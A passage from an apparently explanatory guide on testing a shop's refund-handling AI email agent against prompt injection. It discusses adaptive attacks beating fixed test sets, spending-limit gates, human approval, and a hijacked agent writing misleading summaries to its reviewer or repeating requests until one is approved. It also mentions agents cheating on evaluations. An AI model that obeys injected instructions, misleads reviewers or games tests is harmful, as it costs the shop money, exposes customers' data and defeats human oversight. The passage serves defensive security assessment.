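At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours. If the AI code review also lists 40 suspected flaws and each takes half an hour to check, that adds 20 hours. The two tasks together take more than a fifth of the 160 hours that two people have in two weeks. Part of the reading is to confirm that each attack reached the model, because an email caught by the spam filter doesn't test the model's resistance. A reported success needs checking too, because agents can cheat in tests, as Hamin and Edelman discuss in *Cheating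 On AI Agent Evaluations*.

### Attacks outside the test set

Schneier sees great progress in blocking specific cases of prompt injection, and the engineer's 300 emails are specific cases. The 1% bound applies to attacks like the engineer's, but a criminal will look for one that the engineer didn't think of. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound without making it any more relevant to a new attack.

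New attacks can change the result substantially. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack, developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. Anthropic reports a similar gap for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. In 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, while a stronger version succeeded in 90.9% on the same scenarios. Those attackers had trained on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each, which few criminals would, so the 90.9% reflects conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

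A good result in one product may not carry over to another. Saban found no successful attacks in those 140 trials on browser agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But when the same models were used as coding agents, one type of handwritten attack succeeded in all 40 trials on Sonnet 4.6. The shop therefore can't rely on the model provider's browser tests.

The assessors reserve two days for attacks outside their plan. The tester, who did not write the 300 emails, tries to get money by any method. This makes finding a new attack more likely, but it does not produce a statistical bound.

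### Limiting the damage

Since the model may still fail, the developer adds a daily limit to the gate. Once the agent has paid out £500 in a day, every further refund needs an employee's approval. The owner reviews the refunds each morning, so a hijacked agent could pay out at most two days' allowance, or £1,000, before the next review. This limit holds whether attacks succeed 1% or 90% of the time, as long as the gate works and nobody can reach the payment account another way.

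Aljumaily and colleagues tested this kind of protection on two small models with public weights. Behind their strictest gate, the models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, but the gate let only 1.3% and 7.7% through. Combining marked-up text with a detector did worse on the smaller model, at 12%, and better on the larger one, at 0%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the 0% gives little assurance against an attacker who adapts to the detector. A gate also can't detect whether a permitted action rests on a lie, such as a false claim to the shop that the bowl was broken.

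Human approval works best behind such a gate. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer who never tired missed one bad request in ten. Without a gate, a hijacked agent that kept asking still got a severe action approved in 92.6% of cases. The arithmetic is similar to that for repeated attacks, since 25 requests with a 10% chance each give

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

The reviewer's error rate is assumed, but the problem arises with any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers' remedy is to refuse further requests automatically after a fixed number. The shop sets the limit at two per order.

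The assessors find one more weakness when they look at the approval screen together. The screen shows the employee the agent's summary of the customer's email, and a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. The tester had counted the employee as an independent check, while the engineer had not known that anyone relied on the summary. Because of this weakness, the screen now shows the original email and the order record.

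A spending limit does not help with the third claim, because nobody can take back an address once it has leaked. So the developer changes the database search to let the agent retrieve only the sender's own orders. The owner accepts that an attacker can use up the daily £500 on purpose and leave honest customers waiting for an employee.

### The report

The assessors write for the owner, who has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and for whoever tests it next. Their main entries might be:

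| Item | Entry in the shop's report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Emails, attachments, delivery notes, refund code, mail server and approval screen |
| Not tested | The model's training data and the provider's own servers |
| Versions | Model, settings, standing instructions, refund code, filters and permissions, with dates |
| Trials before repair | 300 attacks, six forbidden refunds, all through delivery notes |
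| Trials after repair | 300 new attacks with different wordings, no forbidden refunds, upper bound about 1% for attacks of this kind |
| Remaining risk | A new attack may succeed; losses of up to £500 a day, or £1,000 before the morning check; some delays for honest customers |

OWASP asks for the steps to reproduce each finding and for success rates instead of a simple pass or fail. It also treats gaps in coverage as findings, so the untested parts belong in the body of the report. The report should also include any trials that the assessors excluded. Saban, for example, excluded 18 trials of a banking task because the account balance had changed during the experiment, and disclosed that two of them had counted as successes.

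To record the version, the shop's assessors should note which model answered each request and which settings were in force, not just the model's name. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 tested against the weaker of the two coding attackers, a safety filter sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.8% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic also had to correct earlier results labelled "without thinking" because a changed default had turned on the models' extended reasoning.

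The last page lists the changes that require a new test. If the provider replaces the model, or the shop rewrites the standing instructions, the engineer has to repeat the attack trials, but the tester's results for the gate remain valid. If the gate's code changes, only the tester has to repeat their work. If the shop gives the agent a new tool, lets it read another source of text or raises the £500 limit, both assessors have to start again from the map of data and permissions. The owner should also order new trials when somebody publishes an attack that works on similar agents, even if nothing in the shop has changed.
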